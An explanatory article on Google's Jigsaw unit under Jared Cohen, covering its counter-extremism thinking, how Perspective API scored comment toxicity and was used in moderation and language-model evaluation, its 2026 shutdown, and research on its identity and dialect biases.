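# Jigsaw under Jared Cohen: Perspective API, the Redirect Method and other tools against online harm

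## What was Jigsaw, and what did Jared Cohen want it to do?

Jigsaw is a Google unit in New York that has built technology against online harassment, extremist recruitment, disinformation and censorship. Jared Cohen, a former US State Department official, founded it in 2010 as Google Ideas and led it until 2022. Its best-known product is Perspective API, a free web service that scores text for "toxicity", Jigsaw's term for a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers, researchers and language model developers came to use those scores. Google is closing the service on 31 December 2026.

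### From Google Ideas to Jigsaw

Cohen spent four years on the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's in-house think tank, first under Condoleezza Rice and then under Hillary Clinton. He was a leading advocate of "21st century statecraft", the use of the web and social media in diplomacy, according to the news report *Former State Department official to head 'Google Ideas'* (2010). He also led delegations of technology executives, including Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, as Larson wrote in *Cohen to Leave Department of State to Join Google*. Schmidt recruited him to Google in 2010.

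Cohen called the new unit "basically a think/do tank" (quoted in Weintraub, 2010, *Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt co-author Foreign Affairs piece*). He based much of the model on Policy Planning and said he did not intend to pool all of Google's resources to tackle global challenges. The unit's early work leaned towards convening people and research. Cohen described a two-day summit in Los Angeles on illicit networks, where Google Ideas brought reformed criminals together with former victims, survivors and experts. *In conversation with Google's ideas man* (Maclean's, 2013) noted that Cohen was not an engineer or data scientist. In its first years, the unit resembled a foreign-policy organisation more than a software team.

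That changed, at least on paper, in February 2016. Reisinger (2016) reported in *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'* that Schmidt renamed the unit Jigsaw, called it a technology incubator and gave it the job of using technology on "the toughest geopolitical challenges", among which he counted violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks. Jigsaw sat beside Google under their parent company, Alphabet, until Alphabet moved it back into Google in 2020. Cohen left for the bank Goldman Sachs in 2022, and Yasmin Green, who had been Jigsaw's director of research, became chief executive.

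In January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. Former employees told Forbes that Jigsaw, then a team of about 50 with no revenue, had lost between a third and half of its people. Alphabet gave no figure for Jigsaw.

Jigsaw's main interest in 2026 is public deliberation. It wants to use AI to close the gap between people's wish to shape their world and their ability to do so, which Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era* calls a deficit in "structural agency". One of its projects, an online town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky, drew about 4,000 people in 2025, according to *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025). Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes another, a series of national conversations with more than 2,500 Americans. The City of Chattanooga (2026) opened a third, a pilot on parks and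 public transport, in July.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen's unit held that moderation, usually seen as a limit on speech, could let more people speak, because abuse drives people out of conversations and leads frightened publishers to close them. When Perspective API launched in February 2017, Google cited survey figures in *When computers learn to swear* showing that 72 per cent of American internet users had witnessed harassment online, nearly half had experienced it, and almost a third censored their own posts for fear of retribution. Many news sites had shut their comment sections because sorting the abuse took too much money and labour, which silenced polite commenters as well as abusive ones.

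The argument relies mostly on the self-censorship figure, which is evidence that fear keeps people from posting. But the argument also requires that those people would come back once software had screened out the rude comments, and Google's launch post offered no evidence for that. Software also makes mistakes, and if it removes harmless comments, the gain in speech depends on how many people it brings in, how many it wrongly shuts out, and who they are.

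The argument from scale is stronger. The New York Times had a team that read every comment before publication, an average of 11,000 a day, so it could open comments on only about 10 per cent of its articles. Fortune (2017) inferred that algorithms could let the paper expand its moderation tenfold. That was optimistic compared with the estimate of Bassey Etim, who edited the Times's community pages. He guessed that software could eventually handle 50 to 80 per cent of comments, as David Auerbach reported in MIT Technology Review's *If Only AI Could Save Us from Ourselves* (2016). If software handles a share *a* of the comments, the same staff can cover 1/(1 − *a*) times as many. Etim's range would therefore let them cover two to five times as many, while a tenfold increase would require software to handle 90 per cent. (This assumes that each newly opened article draws as many comments as the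 old ones did. If they drew fewer, software could handle a smaller share.) Even a doubling would be useful, and no newspaper was going to hire enough moderators to achieve it.

Cohen also wanted to make online debate fairer, telling Wired in 2016 that he wanted to take on trolling and other tactics that "give hostile voices disproportionate weight". He argued that a small group can make a view seem more widely held than it is. Using terrorism as his example, he said that ten dollars could buy an account tens of thousands of fake followers, and that automated accounts could take over a comment section and sideline moderate voices.

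Auerbach, a former Google engineer, doubted that the technology served this aim. The system Jigsaw was then testing at the Times compared each comment with examples of good and bad comments it had learned from. It did not follow the discussion as a whole, so a determined troll could get round it with an allusion. The Times already considered abuse under control and mainly wanted to save its moderators' time. Auerbach therefore expected the software to help communities that were already fairly well behaved, and to do little on the open platforms where mobs gather. He also worried that a tool that makes it easy to filter unwanted speech at scale makes it easy for everyone, including the governments of Turkey and China. I find no answer to this worry in Cohen's texts.

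Terrorist groups were recruiting on the same networks that trolls used, and Cohen thought companies had to build defences against this recruitment. He and Schmidt had forecast in their book *The New Digital Age* (2013) that terrorism, war and identity theft would change as another five billion people came online. The critic Evgeny Morozov complained in The New Republic that they took many of their examples out of context. Cohen's later writing on Islamic State (ISIS) is more specific and easier to dispute.

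In *Digital Counterinsurgency*, an essay for Foreign Affairs in late 2015, Cohen described the group's online operation as a pyramid. A small central command issued propaganda and orders. Below it a rank and file of accounts spread the material, sympathisers around the world passed it on and courted recruits one at a time, and tens of thousands of automated accounts multiplied the volume. Blanket suspensions could miss the leaders, who hid behind strict privacy settings and kept few followers. Cohen therefore proposed an order of operations:

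1. Separate the human accounts from the automated ones.
2. Find and suspend the accounts of the central command.
3. Push the remaining supporters out of the open, partly by publicising arrests, and divert those who can still be persuaded with messages fitted to their reasons for joining.

The last step anticipates the Redirect Method, in which Jigsaw used search ads to lead people looking for extremist material to videos that argue against it. Cohen thought an anti-extremist video would do more good with 50,000 of the right viewers than with 50 million random ones.

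Cohen did not expect to destroy ISIS online. He wanted to marginalise it, much as Colombia had driven the FARC guerrillas into the jungle without finishing them off. He admitted that a group in hiding is harder to watch and might splinter into more aggressive factions, but thought this was acceptable because the propaganda reached millions of people every day. He also argued that little would be lost if the effort failed, since nobody who fights online risks injury or death. That leaves out the harm to people whose accounts a platform suspends by mistake, or whom the police investigate because an algorithm tied them to a terrorist's network. In the same essay, Cohen suggested that law enforcement use machine learning to identify, map and deactivate supporters' accounts.

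Cohen thought companies should be involved because ISIS depended on platforms whose owners opposed it. He compared the moderators of online forums to the tribal leaders whose help an army needs in a physical counterinsurgency. He said companies should give moderators tools, including software that could one day flag or block terrorist messages. In a 2015 op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, *How a 'digital surge' can help beat Islamic State*, he added that neither the private and non-profit sectors nor any single government could do the job alone.

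Cohen's emphasis had shifted by the end of his time at Jigsaw. In June 2022 he told the UN Security Council that Russian cyberattacks and disinformation in Ukraine were a "crystal ball" for trouble elsewhere, and he asked states to agree on a doctrine of deterrence for cyberspace, which no company can supply.

### An arm of US foreign policy?

Some critics most feared a coalition of governments and technology companies. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, wrote in Newsweek in 2014 that Cohen's directorate appeared to have crossed into "active corporate intervention in foreign affairs", and suggested the title "director of regime change" for Cohen, as Reisinger reported. Assange also held that Google's geopolitical ambitions were enmeshed with Washington's foreign policy. This is a separate charge, because a company can meddle abroad on its own account.

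Some of the facts are undisputed. During the Iranian protests of 2009, while Cohen was a State Department official, he asked Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey to postpone a maintenance shutdown. Ryan Lizza reported in The New Yorker that this broke President Obama's rule of non-interference and infuriated the White House, so even then Cohen was not simply carrying out policy. The most telling document is an email from July 2012, when Cohen was director of a Google unit. He reportedly told members of Clinton's State Department team that his unit was about to launch a tool to track and map defections from the government side in Syria's civil war.

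Other evidence is weaker. Assange relied on a leaked email from Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, in which outsiders discussed Cohen's activities. The email is hearsay and cannot establish who directed Google Ideas' work. Rumours that Cohen was involved in the Egyptian revolution of 2011 are weaker still; Fast Company, in *The Other Jared* (2017), called them conspiracy theories.

Schmidt replied that Assange was "paranoid about things". He denied that Google had collaborated with the National Security Agency and said the company had encrypted its data to keep governments out. His reply addressed the charge about surveillance but not the one about Cohen's diplomacy. The evidence supports Assange's claim that Google Ideas practised a kind of foreign policy, with close and friendly contacts in the State Department. The claim that Washington controlled the unit is an inference, since none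 of these documents shows an official giving it instructions.

Jigsaw also had official contacts outside Washington. In January 2018 its chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told staff by email that the Crown Prince of Jordan would join them as a research analyst on the geopolitics of cyberwar, according to Vice's *Google's Jigsaw Was Supposed to Save the Internet*. Gissou Nia, a human rights lawyer, objected that an heir to a throne cannot easily set aside his own stake in such work.

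### The Vice investigation

The Jordanian appointment was a minor part of Vice's 2019 article. The article drew on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees, nearly all anonymous. They described poor leadership, complaints to human resources that brought no results, retaliation against people who spoke up, and a particular failure to keep women engineers and researchers. Roughly two dozen people had left since mid-2018, a large number for a team of about 60.

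Anonymous complaints from unhappy staff call for some caution, but Vice had also read internal documents, and one of the critics was named. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's first engineer and later its chief scientist, left in April 2019 and wrote to colleagues about the need for a space "free from retaliation, and more importantly, from fear". He warned against a culture in which "we rewrite our history to our benefit". Jigsaw's leaders had known of trouble since at least 2017, when they responded to a bad staff survey by asking six employees to interview everyone else and write a report. Ellen Pao, a former chief executive of Reddit, told Vice that managers could easily dismiss such a report because no independent party had conducted the research.

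The criticism most relevant to Jigsaw's tools is about publicity. One former employee said that strategic decisions were based on what Cohen thought would get lots of press. Motives are hard to prove, and this person had left several years earlier. Two insiders gave a more concrete example. They said that in 2017 Cohen threatened to shut down Security Planner, an online safety guide that Jigsaw was launching with the research group Citizen Lab, unless Jigsaw's logo was prominent on the homepage.

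A Jigsaw spokesperson denied any issues with retaliation and said that the workplace had improved over the previous two years. Cohen did not respond to Vice before publication. He later told his staff in an email, which Vice published, that as chief executive he was "accountable for past failings". He said that Jigsaw had carried out nearly all the recommendations of the 2017 review, and he listed regular all-hands meetings, jointly set quarterly objectives, a new product director and a committee to speed up decisions. He also wrote that scores in Google's internal staff survey had risen. A former employee in touch with the team had told Vice that it was "business as usual" after the review. In his email, Cohen did not directly address retaliation or the claim that Jigsaw put press coverage ahead of results.

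Jillian York, who directed work on international freedom of expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Vice that people used and valued some of Jigsaw's tools, such as uProxy, which helped users get around censorship. But she considered Perspective API "inherently problematic" and objected that Jigsaw kept developing it without broader input from civil society. On whether Jigsaw was making the internet better, she asked, "Has Jigsaw done any empirical research into the efficacy of their methods?"

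## How did Perspective API score a comment, and what was it used for?

Much of Jigsaw's published research on Perspective API is about how closely software can match people's judgement of a comment. That is narrower than York's question of whether Jigsaw's methods worked. The approach grew out of a study of Wikipedia that Jigsaw ran with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the encyclopaedia.

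### From ratings to scores

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another, and paid online crowd workers to say whether each contained a personal attack. At least ten workers judged every comment. Only 0.9 per cent of a random sample were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. About 17 per cent of the added comments were attacks.

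The workers often disagreed, scoring 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers labelled each comment with the fraction of workers who saw an attack, so a comment got 0.7 if seven in ten did. Classifiers trained on these fractions did better than those trained on majority verdicts, even at predicting the majority verdict.

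For Perspective API, Jigsaw kept the procedure but asked raters about toxicity. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also marked whether it was insulting, threatening, profane, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw trained a separate attribute on each of these marks. Documentation that Modsys reproduces gives a looser rule, in which three to ten raters judged whether each comment was toxic, yes or no.

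Raters judged each comment, and the classifier scored it, without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw's researchers later found that seeing the context changed a significant share of human judgements, but that giving classifiers the context did not seem to improve them.

The classifiers in the Wikipedia study used a "bag of words", which records the words or short strings of letters in a comment and ignores their order. Strings of letters worked better than whole words, probably because a misspelled word still shares some strings with the correct spelling. The best classifier performed as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers. Perspective's production models switched to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways have similar lists, so a neural network can apply what it has learned about one insult to its synonyms.

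Models with a fixed vocabulary still handle creative spelling and mixed-language comments poorly. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, therefore built a multilingual transformer, a neural network that weighs the parts of a text against one another, that reads characters instead of words. They first trained it to fill gaps in billions of comments and web pages, then to recognise toxicity using 38 million labelled records, most of them English. In one test, which replaced letters with lookalikes such as "@" for "a", the new model beat the older Perspective model at every level of substitution, though both got worse as more letters were replaced. Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten new languages, while English and the other existing languages kept their old models at first.

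Jigsaw built another set of models from the New York Times's archive of 16 million moderated comments. These predicted whether a Times moderator would call a comment incoherent, unsubstantial or inflammatory, or would reject it. Bassey Etim told Rieder and Skop that the moderators would have used finer labels if they had known that software would be trained on them. Other news outlets used the "likely to reject" score to find high-quality comments, and so adopted the Times's idea of quality.

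### What a score means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted on GitHub, a score indicates "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having a given attribute. It does not measure severity. MIT Technology Review reported that an early version gave "Trolls are stupid" a toxicity score of 96 per cent. That is defensible as a prediction that readers will find the sentence rude, though it would be absurd as a measure of harm.

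The likelihood that a comment with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are on the site. Jigsaw normalised scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), but no ordinary forum has that balance. Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the dataset, so that toxic comments with this score outnumber harmless ones by four to one. In a forum where only 5 per cent of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. If the forum's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. A threshold that suits one site may therefore be wrong for another.

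### Why Jigsaw advised against automatic moderation

In 2016 Google told Wired that the technology had "a 92% certainty and a 10% false-positive rate", as Business Insider reported. "Certainty" is not a standard measure of accuracy. As an illustration, assume that it meant the share of toxic comments the software caught, and that the second figure was the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged. For 1,000 comments, of which 50 are toxic, the result is:

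| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 855 |

Two flags in three are wrong, because there are so many more harmless comments than harmful ones that a tenth of the harmless comments outnumber nearly all of the harmful ones. This result depends on how Google's figure is interpreted. If Google meant that a tenth of all flags were mistaken, the software would wrongly flag only about five comments.

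The Wikipedia study used a threshold at which the classifier caught 63 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34 per cent of harmless comments, or about one in 300. In 10,000 comments with 90 attacks, the classifier would catch about 57 attacks, miss 33 and wrongly flag 34 harmless comments, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, therefore advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested that moderators use the scores to choose which comments to review, that readers use them to filter what they see, and that commenters use them to reconsider a draft. The same error rates are much less harmful in these uses. In the 1,000-comment example, a moderator who reads only the 141 flagged comments finds 46 of the 50 toxic ones, and a harmless comment is removed only if the moderator also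 misjudges it.

Users of Perspective did not always follow the advice. The Coral Project, which made commenting software for publishers, offered a plugin that warned commenters and rejected comments scoring above a threshold, 0.8 by default. Jigsaw was not strict about the advice either, and in 2021 it promoted the work of FACEIT, a gaming platform that used toxicity scores to warn or ban players and involved a human moderator only on appeal.

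### Publishers and platforms

The New York Times was the showcase for Perspective. Adams (2018), a Jigsaw product manager, reported on Google's blog that the paper had tripled the number of articles open to comments. That is within the range implied by Etim's guess and far below Fortune's tenfold increase. Three years later the paper's community editor, Marcia Loughran, put the increase at "about a third". The two figures may be measured from different starting points, and neither separates the effect of the software from that of any change in staff or policy.

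Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. It said that its partner FACEIT had reported a 20 per cent drop in toxic messages, and that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, had reported cutting human moderation by 60 per cent. In what Jigsaw called a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40 per cent of users changed their comment after Coral's software warned them about it.

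The McClatchy result is the most interesting because it involves no deletion, but a changed comment is not necessarily better. OpenWeb, another commenting platform, found that 44.7 per cent of people who edited their comments removed or replaced offensive words, 7.6 per cent rewrote the whole comment, and nearly half did something else. Jigsaw and its partners reported all these figures in a press release, and none of them measures whether people driven away by abuse came back, which Cohen's case for moderation depended on.

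### Researchers and language model developers

Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and researchers adopted it for work that had little to do with moderating comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it or compared other classifiers with it, 50 were social science studies that used it to measure online discourse, and 18 were critiques. The other 90 concerned language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers used Perspective to evaluate models in 61 of those papers and to filter training text in 29.

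Most of the evaluations are based on RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to select 100,000 sentences from the web, with equal numbers in four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in two. A language model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations, which Perspective scores. One measure is the highest score among the 25, averaged over the prompts. Another is the share of prompts that produce at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, adopted a smaller version with 1,000 prompts and five continuations each. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that this had become the standard evaluation for toxicity, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta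 and Anthropic had used it.

Developers who filter training data use the scores before training, to remove text that Perspective rates as toxic. Vasserman warned that this is "easy to overdo", because the filter also removes harmless text about groups that are often targets of abuse.

Using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to test its output creates a further problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. Suppose Perspective gives low toxicity scores to some kind of veiled insult. The filter leaves these insults in the training data, the model learns to produce them, and it then does well on the benchmark because Perspective still scores them low. The fault would show up only if a different tool or a human reader checked the output.

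### How well did it measure toxicity?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for its central role in research. Part of their case concerns construct validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness *and* a likelihood of driving people away, but Jigsaw told the raters whose labels trained the classifier to look for rudeness *or* some likelihood of driving people away. Friendly swearing that bothers nobody could therefore count as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

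Jigsaw's premise that toxicity drives people away is contested. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. This undermines the premise less than it might appear to, because toxic posts seem to hold some readers' attention and can still drive away the people they target. In a Wikimedia survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of people who had experienced harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. The survey relies on self-reports and concerns harassment, which is worse than rudeness. Together, the findings suggest that the effect of toxicity depends on who is reading, which a single score for a piece of text cannot show.

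Some researchers also used toxicity scores to measure other things. Gervais and others (2025), again as reported by Hartmann and colleagues, compared the scores of tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best result at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds):

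F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.33 means that two in three flags are wrong and that the classifier misses two in three uncivil tweets. The Wikipedia classifier scored 0.63 on the task its makers trained it for, though the comparison is rough because F1 also depends on how common the true cases are. I think much of the blame for the poor result lies with researchers who treated toxicity and incivility as the same thing. But they had no obviously better tool, since Perspective beat the academic models on real-world hate speech even though it performed badly.

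Perspective's clearest failure was that Jigsaw updated its models without letting users keep an old version, and said it could not announce every change. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts for their paper *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They reported 49 per cent fewer toxic prompts than in 2020, although the fall in their own counts, from 21,744 to 11,676, is 46 per cent.

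This could distort any comparison between old and new results. A researcher who scored a new method with the current Perspective, but copied a rival method's score from an older paper, was likely to make the new method look better than it was. One technique's average worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication because Perspective had changed. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models in HELM, 24 changed rank on its main toxicity measure, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the benchmark was still good for rough distinctions. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slang changes and the old models had known faults, but it was wrong to replace the old versions without labelling the new ones. Researchers made the problem worse by reusing old scores when they could have rescored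 the texts.

### The shutdown

Nobody will be able to rescore comments with Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool" and a shift in Jigsaw's mission to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and is not offering help with migration, though it points to other tools that Perspective inspired.

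The reasoning is plausible for publishers, who can switch to newer classifiers, including some that accept a site's own rules as written instructions. It is much weaker for researchers, who need Perspective itself to check old results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will serve as a fixed point of comparison, but researchers cannot use them to score new sentences. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against becoming dependent on a similar tool. OpenAI's free moderation service, an obvious substitute, likewise lets the company change the model without changing its name.

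They have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed, and to fund a successor or hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons. Jigsaw's shutdown notice, which came before the request, offers none of these things. *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, Jigsaw's retrospective, points out that the unit has already shared evaluations, training data and benchmarks. The shared data is incomplete, partly because some contributors did not want their comments made public. That justifies withholding those comments, and perhaps being careful with models trained on them, but not withholding the guidelines.

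## Whom did Perspective API misjudge, and could the bias be fixed?

In 2017 the technology site Engadget tested Perspective API on short sentences. "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87 per cent, while "I am a man" scored very low, as Roberts (2017) reported in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*. A site using the Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the first sentence. Jigsaw responded that Perspective was an early-stage technology that "will naturally improve over time". It did improve, but Jigsaw's researchers had to find the cause and change the training data.

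### Why identity terms raised the score

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the company that certain words keep online. The Jigsaw team examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In their test set, which came from the same source, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

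0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

or six times the normal rate. The classifier could therefore do fairly well by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse, and the data held too few harmless uses to correct it.

This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes. The imbalance varied a lot between words. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" four times, but "black" was only slightly more common and "heterosexual" was rarer. In Engadget's sentence, "gay" probably raised the score more than "black" did, although Perspective's live models also used data from outside Wikipedia.

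Whether such a bias harms anyone depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss any subject in which the word "gay" naturally comes up. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that the unfairness can be reversed if moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, because comments containing "gay" then appear before the others. If the moderators publish comments in batches, the bias may affect nobody.

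### Adding harmless examples

Jigsaw addressed the bias by adding harmless uses of identity terms to the training data. The researchers drew up a list of 51 terms and identified those most over-represented in toxic comments. For each of these, they added harmless text containing the term until the share of toxic examples among comments with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because short comments are more often toxic and the neural network was sensitive to length.

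The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. To check, they had 1,000 examples labelled, and 99.5 per cent were confirmed as harmless. They added 4,620 examples in total, less than 4 per cent of the original training set.

To test the result, they wrote template sentences and put each identity term into them. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They compared the original classifier with the rebalanced one and with a control, to which they had added 4,620 random examples from Wikipedia articles. The control let them check whether any improvement came just from having more text.

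One of their measures adds up, over all the terms, the distance between the false positive rate for that term and the overall rate:

false positive gap = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A false positive gap of zero means the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often whichever term they contain. The false negative gap is the equivalent measure for toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The researchers measured overall accuracy with AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

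| | Original | Random text added | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative gap | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Rebalancing cut the false positive gap by 29 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding random text did not help, which supports the researchers' account of the cause. The reported gaps presumably add up the ten training runs that the researchers did for each version, because a single classifier tested on about 50 terms could not have a gap above about 50. If so, the average distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to just under 11, a real improvement for very little work, though most of the disparity remained.

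### Measuring what was left

Jigsaw also had to correct its own measure of bias. Dixon and colleagues had proposed pinned AUC, which mixes comments about one group with a sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reported that the measure is ineffective when some groups attract a larger share of toxic comments than others, as happens in real comments. The template sentences were designed to avoid this problem.

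Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with three narrower measures. Each is an AUC, but each compares different comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the same group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell abuse from ordinary talk about that group.
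- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value warns of false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value warns that the classifier will miss abuse of the group.

Suppose that three harmless comments containing an identity term score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.87, and that three toxic comments without one score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This gives nine pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment. The harmless comment at 0.3 scores below all three toxic comments, the one at 0.6 below two of them, and the one at 0.87 below only one. Six of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. No threshold separates the harmless comments from the toxic ones. A site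 that flags all three toxic comments must also flag two harmless ones, and it can avoid flagging any harmless comment only by missing two toxic ones.

Subgroup AUC alone would miss this kind of bias. If a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every comment about a group, the toxic ones still rank above the harmless ones within that group. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, such a shift left subgroup AUC at a perfect 1.0 while BPSN AUC fell to 0.76.

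They then compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had released in August 2018 after rebalancing the data. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The original model's 0.43 was worse than chance, meaning that more often than not it scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without the word.

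Retraining improved the model less by another measure, the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless sentences about a group with those of other harmless sentences. It is 0 if the scores do not differ systematically and 0.5 if the group's sentences always score higher. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than one without it about 97 per cent of the time. After retraining, these sentences scored below most toxic ones, but a site with a low threshold would still have treated them differently from other harmless sentences.

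Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. Jigsaw therefore had crowd workers rate 1.8 million comments for toxicity and mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. The workers could catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of words would miss. About 28 per cent of the comments that mentioned gay people were rated toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments.

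On real comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth model did better than the first for most groups. The exceptions included comments about black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths, partly because the first model had been less biased on long comments. Adding harmless text helped mainly the groups Jigsaw had added it for, so Jigsaw had to think of each group in advance. Rieder and Skop noted that its list of terms covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but had no markers of social class.

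Jigsaw then opened the problem to outsiders. Its *Research* page describes how it released the roughly two million comments from the defunct Civil Comments platform through a competition on Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning contests. Jigsaw ranked the entries using the new bias measures, which gave competitors a reason to reduce bias as well as the overall error rate. Rieder and Skop called such contests a common form of free labour in the technology industry. The contests also gave other researchers data they could keep working with.

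### Dialect, other languages and veiled hate

Adding harmless text works when the labels are right but the sample is lopsided, and does much less if the raters misjudge what they read. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of such misjudgement in two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection. The first classified 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as "offensive", against 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English, the variety their method associated with white Americans. The second wrongly classified 26.0 and 4.5 per cent, respectively, as "abusive".

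Those error rates are for the researchers' own classifiers, and their evidence about Perspective is thinner. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African-American English understand as harmless, a toxicity score of 95 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for "I saw him yesterday". In December 2018 the researchers ran large numbers of tweets through Perspective. The correlation between African-American English and toxicity scores was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections. In a broader collection of ordinary tweets it was only 0.06, and the correlation between scores and users' self-reported African-American identity was 0.04. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to everyday use, because one labelled collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database. The correlations also don't show whether high-scoring tweets were misjudged or actually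 rude. Perspective clearly misread some phrases, but these results do not establish how often it misjudged black users in practice.

Sap and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average answer for tweets in African-American English was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when the instructions gave the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the result suggests that Perspective's raters, who saw only the text, may have judged African-American English too harshly. Later research by Jigsaw found that raters' own identities affected how they labelled comments about identity. Correcting this kind of bias means paying better-informed people to label the data again, which costs far more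 than copying sentences from Wikipedia.

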